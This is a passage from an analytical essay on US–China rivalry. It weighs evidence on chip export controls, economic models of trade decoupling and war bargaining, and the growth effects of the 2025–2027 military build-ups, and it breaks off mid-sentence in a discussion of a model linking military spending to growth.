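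The narrowing gap therefore shows that leaky controls did not keep China far behind, but it does not show what tighter controls would do. Chinese firms smuggle chips and rent them abroad, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet a full substitute. But China's government has discouraged purchases even when the United States allowed them. It raised security concerns about the H20 after the United States approved its sale. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that in December 2025, days after Trump announced the H200 sales, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip. Loosening the controls may no longer be enough to make China depend on American chips again.

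A chip shortage may also hurt the Chinese military less than Chinese business. Serving hundreds of millions of customers takes far more chips than most military projects do, and because the military can draw on civilian industry, it is likely to get the chips it needs first. The controls would then slow China's commercial use of AI more than its weapons research, unless the military depends on models that only a large commercial developer can afford to train.

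## Simulations of US–China decoupling, lost output and the risk of war

Tariffs and export controls have so far separated only parts of the American and Chinese economies. A complete break hasn't happened, so economists simulate one with models of world trade. Their estimates of the loss range from under 1% to 12% of output, so the effect in the second link of Kawoomba's claim, that less trade lowers growth, could be trivial or serious. Much of the disagreement is about whether a country that stops buying from its rival also stops learning from it.

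### Why standard models find small losses

In the simplest standard models, one formula gives the effect of a foreign trade shock on a country's real income:

new income ÷ old income = (new domestic share ÷ old domestic share)^(−1/θ)

The domestic share is the fraction of a country's spending that goes on its own goods and services. The trade elasticity, θ, measures how strongly buyers react to the cost of trade. If θ is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of imports cuts purchases of them by about 5%. If decoupling then raises the domestic share from 85% to 90%, with θ still at 5, income falls to (0.90 ÷ 0.85)^(−0.2) ≈ 0.989 of its previous level, a loss of about 1.1%.

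The loss is small because people who switch easily to domestic goods don't lose much by switching, and because most spending, on things like rent and health care, never involved imports. If the same country stopped trading altogether, its domestic share would rise to 100% and it would lose 3.2%, the most it could lose from any trade barrier in this model. The imagined cold war reduces output by about 5% after ten years, so lost trade alone could not account for that loss here.

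The simplest formula leaves out supply chains. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026) extends it to include them (GVC means "global value chain"). When imported steel becomes more expensive, so do machines, and then so do the goods made with them. If half of firms' costs are inputs from other firms, these rounds of price increases add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which doubles the exponent. The loss in the example rises from 1.1% to 2.3%.

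Even so, their model implies that the United States would lose only about 3% of its consumption, and China about 4%, from ending all its foreign trade. For the United States, Serfaty and Stumpner cite simple models in which the loss is 0.7 to 1.4%, and one by Baqaee and Farhi in which it reaches 13% because firms in that model can hardly replace one kind of input with another. The choice of model alone therefore changes the largest possible American loss almost twentyfold, before any differences between decoupling scenarios.

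### How lost ideas enlarge the loss

All these models hold each country's technology fixed. Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, let it change through knowledge diffusion. In their model, managers learn from the inputs they buy. A carmaker that imports a better gearbox, for example, can study it and improve its own designs. The productivity of a new idea is

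z = o × (z′)^β

where o is the manager's own insight, z′ is the supplier's productivity, and β measures how much the supplier contributes. A firm uses the idea only if it beats what the firm already does. Learning takes time, so this period's imports affect the next period's technology.

Adding up the ideas from all suppliers shows how fast a country's technology improves. With a single industry, the improvement is proportional to the sum, over all supplying countries, of

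(share of inputs from that country)^(1−β) × (that country's technology level)^β

The full model repeats this for six industries and gives more weight to the inputs that each industry uses most.

A hypothetical example shows why a poor country loses more than a rich one when trade stops. Suppose the poor country has a technology level of 1 and the rich one a level of 4, each buys 15% of its inputs from the other, and β is 0.44. The poor country's sum is 1.55, with 0.91 from its own suppliers and 0.64 from the rich country's. Without trade, the sum falls to 1, so its technology improves 35% more slowly. The rich country's sum falls only 9%, from 2.03 to 1.84, because it had less to learn from its partner.

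Under the formula, a partial break also does much less harm than a complete one, because the first few imports from a country bring most of the ideas. If the poor country cuts its imports by two-thirds, from 15% of inputs to 5%, its technology improves only 15% more slowly.

Góes and Bekkers chose β by simulating 2004–2019 and looking for the value that best reproduced how fast ten regions grew and how much their growth differed. With β at 0.44, the model's average growth rate is 3.6% a year, the same as the actual rate. Without diffusion, it is 2.2%.

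The argument is weakest in how it explains catch-up by poorer countries. After allowing for growth in the workforce and in capital, the model attributes most of the remaining catch-up to imported inputs. Some of it surely came from market reforms, better schooling and foreign-owned factories. If so, the true β is lower and decoupling would cost less. The choice of β matters a lot, because raising it from 0.44 to just 0.50 lifts the simulated growth rate to 5%. However, the model also leaves out what firms learn from foreign investment, which a real break would probably reduce.

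### Losses in the two blocs

For their main scenario, Góes and Bekkers divided the world into two blocs according to how countries vote at the United Nations. The Western bloc includes the United States, the European Union, Japan, other rich countries and Latin America. The Eastern bloc includes China, Russia, India and much of the rest of Asia and Africa. A permanent rise of about 160 percentage points in trade costs then eliminates 98% of trade between the blocs.

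In the years to 2040, real income in the Eastern regions is 8 to 12% lower than it would have been, with a median loss of 10.5%. Western regions lose 1 to 8%, with a median of 4%. These are averages over the whole period, so the gap at the end may be larger. If a 12% average shortfall built up steadily over twenty years, annual growth would be roughly a percentage point lower, twice the slowdown in the imagined cold war.

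Lost ideas account for most of the damage in India, which loses 1 to 2% when the simulation leaves them out and a further 7 to 10% when it includes them. Including them adds hardly anything to Russia's loss, because Russia started out richer and bought relatively few inputs from the West. In the Western bloc, technology improves almost as fast as before, so nearly all the loss is a one-time drop in income. The simulation therefore provides much stronger evidence that rivalry slows growth in poorer countries than that it does so in the United States.

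The results depend heavily on which countries belong to which bloc. If Latin America moves to the Eastern bloc, its losses more than double and China's shrink by about a percentage point. The two worst-hit regions are India and the poorer countries grouped with it. But India has a border conflict with China and may well refuse to join a Chinese bloc, so the largest simulated losses may not occur.

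The American result is also doubtful. The model starts from output per worker in 2014, so American firms in the model have little to learn from Chinese ones. That is hard to reconcile with China's present strength in batteries and electric cars.

A break limited to electronic equipment reduces real income far less, by between 0.4 and 1.9% depending on the region. China's electronics industry loses about as much productivity as in the complete break, but the country's other industries are barely affected. This scenario is the closest to the chip controls, although it is much broader because it stops nearly all trade in electronics between the blocs.

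A government that doubled the share of output it spends on weapons research would spend 76% more on that research even if its economy were 12% smaller.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The IMF's study of technological decoupling found losses of about 5% of GDP for many economies. In a broader survey, IMF staff put the cost of trade fragmentation at 0.2% to 7% of world output, or 8 to 12% in some countries if technological decoupling is added. Góes and Bekkers found the same 8 to 12% range for the Eastern bloc, so the two may not be independent evidence. The World Economic Forum has published a figure of 6.4%. Serfaty and Stumpner found that a complete break between a Western and an Eastern bloc would reduce world consumption by only about 0.8%.

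Much of this range comes from differences between the scenarios. Serfaty and Stumpner's Eastern bloc contains only China, Hong Kong, Russia and Belarus, and dozens of neutral countries trade with everyone, whereas the simulation by Góes and Bekkers has no neutral countries.

The damage also depends on the kind of barrier between the blocs. Tariffs bring in revenue, whereas bans, inspections and paperwork use up resources. Economists call these "iceberg" costs, as if part of every shipment melted on the way. If barriers rise by 20%, world consumption falls by 0.5% with iceberg costs and by 0.2% with tariffs. Export controls are closer to iceberg costs, so an estimate based on tariffs will understate their damage.

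The elasticity matters just as much. In the simple formula, a country with a domestic share of 85% that stops all trade loses 3.2% if θ is 5, 7.8% if θ is 2, and 15% if θ is 1. Elasticities are usually lower in the short run because factories need time to replace suppliers. Serfaty and Stumpner assume that wages adjust and everyone finds work, so their results apply after the worst disruption has passed.

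Losses from missing parts shrink over time as firms find new suppliers, while losses from missing ideas grow because each year's lost learning adds to the last. A simulation of the first year and one of the first twenty years could therefore both show a 5% loss for different reasons.

Assigning countries to blocs involves some guesswork in all of these studies. *Playing with Blocs* (2024), by Bonadio and colleagues, tries to reduce it by using trade between 2015 and 2023 to work out which countries are moving towards the United States, China or neither. These data are better evidence about trade than UN votes are, but a country's behaviour during a few years of tariffs may not predict what it would do if it had to choose a side.

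### Why neutral countries may gain

When the two blocs stop buying from each other, neutral countries can sell to both. Vietnam, for example, can export goods to the United States that Americans used to buy from China. The table shows Serfaty and Stumpner's estimates of how consumption would change if iceberg costs between the blocs rose by 20%.

| Country | Other countries stay neutral | Other countries join China's bloc |
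|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.25% | −0.81% |
| China | −0.98% | −1.00% |
| South Korea | −1.34% | −3.17% |
| Vietnam | +0.56% | −5.57% |
| Mexico | +0.12% | −3.89% |
| India | +0.05% | −1.26% |

South Korea is in the Western bloc in both columns and suffers because it trades so much with China. China gains nothing from having more allies in this scenario, presumably because the barriers then cover more of its trade.

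Most neutral countries would rather stay neutral, and many bloc members would do better by leaving. A bloc may therefore hold together only if its leader threatens or rewards its members. If every neutral country had to choose, all of them would eventually join the Western bloc, because it starts with 57% of world output and the Eastern bloc with 21%. They would join in eight rounds, with Mexico among the first and China's neighbours among the last. This result assumes that countries care only about trade, which is unlikely for those that border China.

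Neutral countries' gains also depend on neither bloc raising trade barriers against them. The American tariffs of 2025 hit Vietnam and Mexico as well as China, so those countries gained less of an advantage than the model gives them. The model also excludes new trade routes through neutral countries. In the model, Chinese goods can reach the United States through Vietnam only in industries where such trade already existed, which probably overstates how complete the break would be.

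### Why both sides may choose a tariff war

A tariff can benefit the bloc that imposes it, because a large buyer that buys less can push down its suppliers' prices. Serfaty and Stumpner estimated the effects of 20% tariffs on American and Chinese consumption, assuming that all the neutral countries had joined China's bloc:

| | No tariff by China's bloc | 20% tariff by China's bloc |
|---|---|---|
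| No tariff by US bloc | no change for either | US −0.52%, China +0.54% |
| 20% tariff by US bloc | US +0.33%, China −0.65% | US −0.30%, China −0.30% |

Each country is better off imposing a tariff whatever the other does, but if both impose one, both end up worse off than under free trade. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As in the security dilemma, two governments acting sensibly can harm each other, but here it can happen without either fearing an attack. A trade war between the United States and China therefore does not prove that military rivalry reduced their trade.

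### How trade affects bargaining over war

Decoupling could also change the chance of a war. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) combines a trade model with a model of how two governments negotiate during a dispute. War destroys wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both governments prefer to fighting. In the model, they sometimes fail to reach it because each leader has private information about how damaging a war would be.

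Mayer and colleagues start from the opportunity cost of war, which is the consumption a country would lose by going from peace to war, including through lost trade. They assume a conventional war that cuts each side's output by 13% and makes trade between the two countries nearly 60% more expensive. On that assumption, the opportunity cost to the United States peaked at 14.4% of consumption in 2014. Lost trade accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of this, and war damage for the rest.

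The negotiation has four steps:

1. Each leader privately learns that war would cost less than the public estimate, and perhaps even bring a gain.
2. Each announces a cost, which may be false.
3. If the two announced costs add up to more than zero, peace holds. The leader who announced the higher cost then gives the other a concession worth half the difference.
4. If they add up to less than zero, the talks fail and war begins.

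The concession could be territory, control of a waterway or something less tangible, such as prestige. Each leader is tempted to announce a low cost, because the side that seems readier to fight gets a better deal. The best announcement for the United States is

⅔ × true US cost + 1/12 × US opportunity cost − ¼ × Chinese opportunity cost

and China's is the mirror image. Suppose that both opportunity costs are 14% of consumption. If the true costs are also 14%, each leader announces 7% and peace holds easily. But if private information lowers each true cost to 3%, each announces about −0.3%, as if it would gain from fighting. The talks fail, although both countries would have been better off at peace.

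Averaged over all the secrets the leaders might hold, the results are

chance of peace = [(US cost + Chinese cost) ÷ η]², up to a maximum of 1

average US concession = (US cost − Chinese cost) ÷ 2

Here the costs are the public opportunity costs, and η measures how much the leaders' private information can vary. Trade makes peace more likely by raising the combined cost of war. It also shifts bargaining power towards the country that depends less on trade.

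Mayer and colleagues applied the model to trade between 1995 and 2020. In the model, China had more to lose from a war in the mid-1990s and made concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. As the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, its advantage shrank, and it had practically disappeared by 2015. Nobody has matched these simulated concessions with actual diplomatic agreements.

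### The best tariff when war is possible

In the simulations, a US tariff on Chinese goods hardly changes the concessions the United States would have to make for peace, because it reduces what both countries would lose in a war. The tariff makes the United States less dependent on China, which on its own would let it concede less. But it also lowers Chinese wages relative to American ones, so Chinese buyers replace American goods with cheaper Chinese ones, and China becomes less dependent on the American market.

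If importing from China becomes 25% more expensive, Chinese sales to the United States fall by about two-thirds, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully drops from 100% to about 97%. The combined cost of war falls by only 1.5%, but the formula squares that cost, so the chance of peace falls by about twice as much.

In the model, if American leaders ignored the risk of war, their best tariff on China would be 13%, on top of the barriers that existed in 2018. If they considered that risk, it would be 8%. Both figures assume that China doesn't retaliate, but it did in 2018 and 2025, and Serfaty and Stumpner found that retaliating is its best response. The 25% tariffs that the United States put on many Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 were well above both figures.

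The argument reverses if war is already likely. A country that expects to fight gains more from being able to do without its enemy's goods than it loses from weaker deterrence. In the model, the best tariff climbs back to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 60%. Expecting war could therefore justify decoupling, but only for someone who thinks a serious dispute has at least a 40% chance of ending in war.

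### How much the 8% figure depends on its assumptions

Nobody can measure η, so Mayer and colleagues set it at the value that made peace only just certain in 2018. Even a small loss of trade therefore makes war possible in the model. If η were 5% lower, the combined cost of war could fall by 5% before war became possible. A 25% rise in import costs lowers that cost by only about 1.5%, so it would not make war more likely, and the best tariff would return to about 13%. Mayer and colleagues found that the best tariff rises as the world gets more dangerous, but by their own formula it should also rise if the world is slightly safer than they assumed.

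Nuclear weapons are a more serious problem for the model, which assumes a conventional war that leaves the workforce the same size. The wars that occur in the model reduce US consumption by only about 3.5% on average, because negotiation prevents the most destructive ones. A leader who expects a war to destroy whole cities will hardly be swayed by the loss of another 1.3% of consumption from reduced trade. Trade would then do little to prevent war, so decoupling would add little to the risk.

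But if decoupling did make nuclear war even slightly more likely, the expected loss would outweigh any gain from a tariff. Suppose a tariff raises American consumption by 0.05%, about the size of the gains in this model, and a war would cut consumption by half. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of war would then cancel out the gain. The model's conclusion that the risk of war shouldn't be ignored is therefore more reliable than its estimate of the best tariff.

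Weapons appear only in an extension of the model, where a stronger military improves a country's chance of winning and gets it larger concessions. It doesn't change the chance of war, because one side expects to gain what the other expects to lose. According to estimates cited in the paper, the ratio of the two sides' chances of winning rises with roughly the square root of the ratio of their military strength. A country that doubles its strength against an equal rival would therefore raise its chance of victory from 50% to about 59%. But the extension assumes that each side's strength is fixed and publicly known. In a real arms race, governments build in secret and misjudge each other, which could make the talks more likely to fail.

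Another extension gives one country an autocratic leader who benefits personally from war. If those benefits are worth 2% of consumption and the combined cost of war is 28%, the chance of peace falls from 100% to 86%, a much larger effect than the tariff's. According to the paper, such a leader would not change the best tariff, but this holds only if the benefits of war are public knowledge and unrelated to trade.

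The model also takes disputes as given and excludes other countries from them. But trade can itself cause disputes, as it did over rare earths. A war between the United States and China would probably start over Taiwan and could draw in Japan, so trade involving other countries also matters for peace.

### Expected trade and preparations for war

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders' expectations of future trade affect the risk of war more than current trade does. A government that depends heavily on trade with a rival has good reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue, but if it expects the rival to cut it off, it has reason to fight soon, before losing the trade weakens it. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the United States stopped selling to it. Japan's leaders attacked while they still had oil reserves.

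The value a government places on trade with a rival can depend heavily on how long it expects the trade to last. Suppose the trade is worth 1.3% of consumption a year, and the government values next year's consumption 5% less than this year's. The trade is worth 26% of a year's consumption if the government expects it to last forever, but only about 2.4% if it expects the trade to end in two years. A model that uses only today's trade would give the same chance of war in both cases.

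This is a weakness in the model by Mayer and colleagues, although they could partly fix it by using expected trade to calculate the cost of war. It also means that a credible plan to end trade in five years could weaken the incentive for peace now, while trade continues. The short extensions of the US–China tariff truce may do some of the same harm. But Copeland's argument is harder to test than one about trade flows, because leaders' expectations aren't recorded the way trade is, and once a war has started it is easy to assume that they were pessimistic.

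*Strategic (Dis)integration* (2024), by Becko and O'Connor, models countries that adjust their trade and industries in peacetime so that prices will turn against the enemy if a conflict comes. Trade can also serve as a commitment in their model, because a country that has made itself dependent on a rival has more to lose from a later conflict. Unlike Mayer and colleagues, they don't work out how these policies change the chance that a dispute becomes a war.

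Alekseev and Lin, in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (2024), focused on dual-use goods. They used records of military purchases to identify the industries that matter most for defence, and treated national security as an externality, much as Joanne Gowa did. If the security risk comes from a few industries, a government has little reason to tax toys and furniture to deal with it. Restricting only those industries would also preserve most of the trade that gives both countries something to lose from a war.

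## The military build-up of 2025 and 2026 and its cost in growth

Apart from any lost trade, rivalry could slow growth because military spending crowds out private investment and research. How much it slows growth depends on the size of the build-up, how governments pay for it, and whether the research they fund helps civilian industry.

### What the United States and China are spending

SIPRI puts American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and Chinese spending at an estimated $336 billion, up 7.4% after inflation. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024. American spending fell in 2025 mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, after approving $127 billion over the previous three years, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026).

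China's official military budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion. SIPRI's estimate is higher because it includes items that China leaves out, such as the paramilitary police and some military research. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90% more than it announces. Even at the top of that range, Chinese military spending would be about 2.4% of GDP, compared with 3.1% for the United States. For 2026, China announced an increase of about 7%, similar to those of recent years.

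The American budget is changing much faster. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) compares what Congress authorized for the 2026 fiscal year with what President Trump requested for 2027:

| Billions of dollars | 2026 authorized | 2027 requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons research, development and testing | 145.7 | 218.8 | +50% |
| Weapons purchases | 161.7 | 257.1 | +59% |
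| Operations and maintenance | 291.5 | 338.6 | +16% |
| Military personnel | 193.2 | 205.1 | +6% |
| Nuclear work at the Energy Department | 34.3 | 41.4 | +21% |
| Total, with smaller items | 890.6 | 1,141.7 | +28% |

These increases look larger than they are because the 2026 column leaves out about $150 billion of one-time defence money that Congress passed in 2025. MeriTalk reports that the full 2027 request is $445 billion, or 44%, above the previous year's level, which implies that the previous level was about $1 trillion. The Pentagon's ordinary budget request for 2027 is $1.1 trillion, about 9% above that.

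The rest of the 44% is another $350 billion that Trump wanted Congress to pass separately through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported in June that the senior Republican appropriators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins doubted it would pass. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the items that reconciliation was meant to fund into their ordinary spending bill. They kept the total close to Trump's request, so other military programmes would get less.

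### Weapons research

Kawoomba's claim depends most on the research budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the $1.07 trillion bill at 3.22% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33.3 trillion. The $218.8 billion requested for weapons research would then be 0.66% of GDP, up from roughly 0.46% in 2026. If the higher share lasted ten years while rivalry cut annual growth from 3% to 2.5%, the United States would still spend about 36% more on weapons research in the tenth year than it would with the 2026 share and 3% growth.

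Part of this increase may come from moving research from one-time bills into the ordinary budget. Most of the money goes to developing and testing particular weapons, and only a little to basic science. The House version of the spending bill includes over $7.5 billion for hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and for test sites, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

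The Pentagon also plans to bring its drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo reported by DefenseScoop in December 2026. But governments have only just agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons.

It is much harder to tell whether China is doing the same, because it doesn't publish a budget for weapons research. In a 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, it said that 41% of its 2017 military budget went on equipment, a category that combines research with purchases and repairs. China tested prototypes of two advanced combat aircraft in 2025, the J-36 and J-50, so its research is producing new weapons. But it isn't publicly known whether that research is taking a growing share of the Chinese economy, as Kawoomba's example requires.

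### Nuclear weapons and missile defence

China's nuclear forces have grown much faster than its military budget. SIPRI's yearbooks put the Chinese stockpile at about 260 warheads in 2016 and 600 in January 2025, an increase of 130%, while China's total military spending rose by 62%. In December 2025 the Pentagon said China was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The American stockpile shrank over the same period, to about 3,700.

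New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States can now add stored warheads to its existing missiles, which would cost far less than building new missiles. China never joined the treaty, but its growing arsenal made the limits harder to defend in Washington, where many officials want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. The United States is also designing new weapons. Newsroom America reports that Senate documents revealed a nuclear bomb called the B94, which experts expect to replace an older bomb and penetrate underground targets.

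Missile defence can lead a rival to build more missiles. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an American first strike could destroy 90% of China's 600 warheads and American defences could stop half of the remaining 60. China could still hit the United States with 30 warheads. If better defences stopped 80%, only 12 would get through, and China would need 1,500 warheads to get the number back to 30. China could also hide its missiles better or put more of them on submarines. Each of these responses would look threatening in Washington even if both governments wanted only to prevent an attack, which is the security dilemma again.

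Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, could prompt China to build more weapons. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion for it in 2027, along with $35.6 billion for air and missile defence. Chinese officials have objected that the project could start an arms race in space. Golden Dome can't have started China's build-up, because satellite images showed China building hundreds of missile silos in 2021, four years before Trump announced the shield. Worry about earlier American defences may have contributed.

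### How much of this is an arms race

China's total military spending has only kept pace with its economy. The nuclear build-up is better evidence of an arms race, because China expanded its nuclear forces far faster than the rest of its military. SIPRI links the overall spending to the Chinese military's goal of modernizing all its forces by 2035. China could have set that goal in response to American power without adjusting its spending to each year's American budget.

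Growth and military spending are commonly linked in other countries too. Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Spending*, the annexes to an IMF study, found that since the Cold War an extra percentage point of GDP in government revenue has been followed the next year by about 0.35 points more military spending. Economic growth had no clear effect of its own after they controlled for revenue, so it probably affects military budgets mainly by increasing tax revenue. Outside fragile states and poorer commodity exporters, neither growth nor revenue predicted when sudden large build-ups began, but fighting on a country's own territory did. A slowdown may therefore trim a routine budget without preventing a surge by a government that feels threatened. Kawoomba's example depends on a surge, and China's total military spending hasn't had one.

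American lawmakers cite China among several countries as a reason for spending more. The Senate Appropriations Committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and says military operations in 2026 exposed how small American stocks of munitions were. Its bill puts $40.6 billion into long-term contracts for nine types of munition, including Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Both would be useful in a war with China, but the immediate shortage came from other fighting. Rogers said any separate defence bill would have to address a budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee say the administration also sought $67 billion because of the war with Iran, which they call unnecessary and illegal.

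The appropriators want steady annual increases, complaining that one-time money gives arms companies little reason to build new production lines. That is a reasonable point about industry, but annual increases would also support the committee's power over the budget.

China's neighbours show clearer signs of reacting to China. Taiwan raised its military spending by 14% in 2025, its largest increase since at least 1988, as Chinese military exercises around the island intensified. Japan's spending rose by 9.7%, under a plan that SIPRI says reflects concerns about China and North Korea. Pressure from Trump and doubts about American protection also contributed to the region's increases. Europe's 14% increase was mainly a response to Russia.

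In 2027, the extra $350 billion could have taken American spending past Michael Wallace's 10% threshold for an arms race, though China would still have been below it. The evidence fits a limited arms race in nuclear weapons and some new technologies, while military budgets also grow for other reasons. Attributing the whole American increase to China would therefore overstate the cost of the rivalry.

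### What military build-ups have done to growth

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) has a chapter on military build-ups in 164 countries since 1946. It identifies 215 "booms", defined as build-ups in which military spending, averaged over two years, rose by at least one percentage point of GDP. A typical boom lasted about two and a half years and raised military spending by 2.7 percentage points of GDP. Governments borrowed to pay for about two-thirds of the increase.

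China is not in a boom by this definition, because its military spending has hardly changed as a share of GDP. The American budget for 2027, including nuclear work, would be about 3.4% of GDP without the extra $350 billion and about 4.5% with it. Only the larger budget could lead to a boom, and only if spending stayed at that level long enough to raise the two-year average.

Economists usually measure the short-run effect on the economy with a multiplier:

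multiplier = change in GDP ÷ change in military spending

If a government spends an extra $100 billion and GDP rises by $100 billion, the multiplier is 1. GDP includes what the government buys, so the rest of the economy neither shrinks nor grows. With a multiplier of 0.6, other output would fall by $40 billion, and with a multiplier of 1.5 it would grow by $50 billion.

After a peacetime boom in military spending, GDP was over 3% higher than it would otherwise have been, and prices were up by about 3.6%. The GDP gain implies a multiplier above 1. But governments tend to spend more on their militaries when revenue is already strong, which makes the spending look better for growth than it is.

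To reduce this problem, the economists looked for booms that began because of foreign threats or alliance commitments. They used the language model GPT-5 to classify the causes of all 116 peacetime booms and checked its answers by hand. That left 59 booms, including American ones that began in 1949, 1965 and 1980, from which they estimated a multiplier of about 1, with a wide margin of error. This estimate is more reliable than the simple comparison, but a foreign threat can also frighten investors and disrupt trade, so these booms don't perfectly isolate the effect of military spending.

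Permanent increases in military spending produced the lasting gains in GDP. After temporary increases, GDP rose for about three years and then fell back. These data give some support to the Senate appropriators' complaint about one-time money, since a firm is more likely to build a factory or train engineers if it expects the orders to continue.

Three years after a boom began, public debt was on average about 7 points of GDP higher than it would otherwise have been. Debt rose by 14 points when there was fighting on the country's own soil and did not rise on average when there wasn't, partly because GDP grew too. The United States fights its wars abroad, so it belongs with the second group. But these averages are only a rough guide to what would happen to American debt, because federal debt is already about as large as GDP and most of the booms took place in poorer countries.

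### How a short-run boost can become a long-run loss

A military build-up adds to growth only while spending is rising. Suppose military spending rises by 1% of GDP and stays there, and each extra dollar raises GDP by a dollar (a multiplier of 1). GDP is 1% higher in the first year, so growth is one percentage point faster that year. In the second year, the extra spending continues but adds nothing more to growth. A new warship also produces no goods, whereas a new factory would have raised output for decades.

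When the government borrows more, it competes with firms for savings and can push up interest rates, which can reduce the number of new factories. The IMF economists looked for this effect in the accounts of 4.6 million firms in 41 countries. A firm that can borrow easily can invest even when it has little cash, but one that can't borrow has to wait for its own profits, so its investment rises and falls with its cash flow. During booms without rising public debt, investment depended less on cash flow, and in defence-related industries the link disappeared. When debt rose, the link grew stronger, which suggests that firms were finding it harder to borrow.

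A rough calculation shows how much this could matter in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that each extra dollar of federal borrowing reduces private investment by 33 cents. If a dollar of private capital produces about 10 cents of output a year, then

annual output lost = extra debt × 0.33 × 0.10

Borrowing an extra 1% of GDP every year for ten years adds about 10% of GDP to the debt, before interest. This leaves the economy about 0.33% smaller than it would otherwise be and lowers annual growth by about 0.03 percentage points. Even if every dollar came out of private investment, annual growth would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of the slowdown in the imagined cold war.

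The calculation could miss shortages of people and parts. During the Korean and Vietnam wars, the American military bought heavily from a few industries, and the cost of moving workers and machines into those industries held back private spending. A government can also avoid borrowing by cutting other programmes. When governments paid for military booms mainly in this way, their other spending, including health and education but excluding interest, fell by more than 20% after inflation within three years. Such cuts might harm long-run growth more than the debt would.

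The benefits of deterrence are missing too. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) reports that output in countries where wars are fought is about 7% lower within five years. If a build-up prevented such a war, it could easily be worth its cost. The IMF chapter cites research by Benmelech and Monteiro, which found that higher military spending slightly reduced conflict in the long run but not in the short run. An average across all countries is weak evidence about a nuclear arms race, in which each side's weapons may make the other more willing to strike first.

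### Whether defence research draws in private research

Military research might crowd out private research by hiring the same scientists, or encourage it by giving firms new ideas and equipment. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) tested both possibilities in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in rich countries and on firms in France.

Like NASA, governments may fund industries that are already doing well, so the researchers used changes in each country's total spending on defence research. When the total rises because of a foreign threat, aerospace usually gets much more of the new money than food processing does. The researchers predicted each industry's funding from its usual share, regardless of how the industry was doing at the time.

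They found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led firms in the same industry to increase their own research by 5 to 6%. If the government funded $10 billion of research in an industry and firms funded $20 billion, an extra $1 billion from the government would lead firms to spend about $1 billion more. A 2019 version of the study also found that firms employed more researchers, so the money didn't only raise the pay of existing ones. The extra private research made the industries more productive.

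This need not conflict with Kantor and Whalley's results for NASA. Kantor and Whalley looked for gains in other industries nearby, whereas Moretti and colleagues looked at private research within the funded industry. Defence money could increase aerospace research without much benefit to other industries nearby.

If defence research draws in private research, rivalry speeds up dual-use technology more than one would expect from government budgets alone, but it also slows growth less. Moretti and colleagues also found that government-funded research in one country led to more private research in the same industry abroad. Their data come mostly from countries that trade freely with each other and are often allies, so secrecy and export controls could make this effect much weaker between the United States and China.

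A sudden 50% increase in defence research might also attract less private research per dollar than the smaller changes in the data, because training new engineers takes years. The IMF chapter gives some evidence that the effect is slow. After adjusting for how fully factories were used, productivity did not clearly rise in the first years after a peacetime boom in defence spending, but it was higher ten years later.

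### A model in which growth rises and then falls

Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, combines crowding out and research benefits in one model. Output is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, multiplied by its productivity A. The military takes a share m of output, and the country invests a share s of what remains. A share δ of the capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then

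g = −δ + s(1 − m)A

With A fixed, a larger military always slows growth. Chakraborty then lets productivity depend on the military burden:

A = A₀(1 + φm − χm²)

Here A₀ is productivity without military spending. The term φm is the benefit of useful military research, and χm² is the harm from too much of it, such as secrecy and the loss of scientists to weapons work. Because the harm rises with the square of m, it is small at first but grows faster than the benefit.

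With the main parameter values in Chakraborty's model, growth is 1% a year with no military spending, peaks at about 1.4% when military spending is 3.2% of GDP, and falls to 0.6% when it is 8%. In the version meant to represent the United States, growth peaks when military spending is 4.8% of GDP.

The position of the peak depends only on φ and χ. The savings rate, s, multiplies the whole expression, so a higher rate makes the curve taller but doesn't move the peak, although Chakraborty writes that it can. Growth rises at first only if φ is greater than 1, meaning that the first point of GDP spent on the military raises productivity by more than 1%. Chakraborty set φ at 5 and χ at 60 to produce a plausible curve, and says these values are not estimates. If φ were 2, the peak would come at about 0.8% of GDP, and both the United States and China would already be well past it. If φ were below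 1, any military spending would slow growth.

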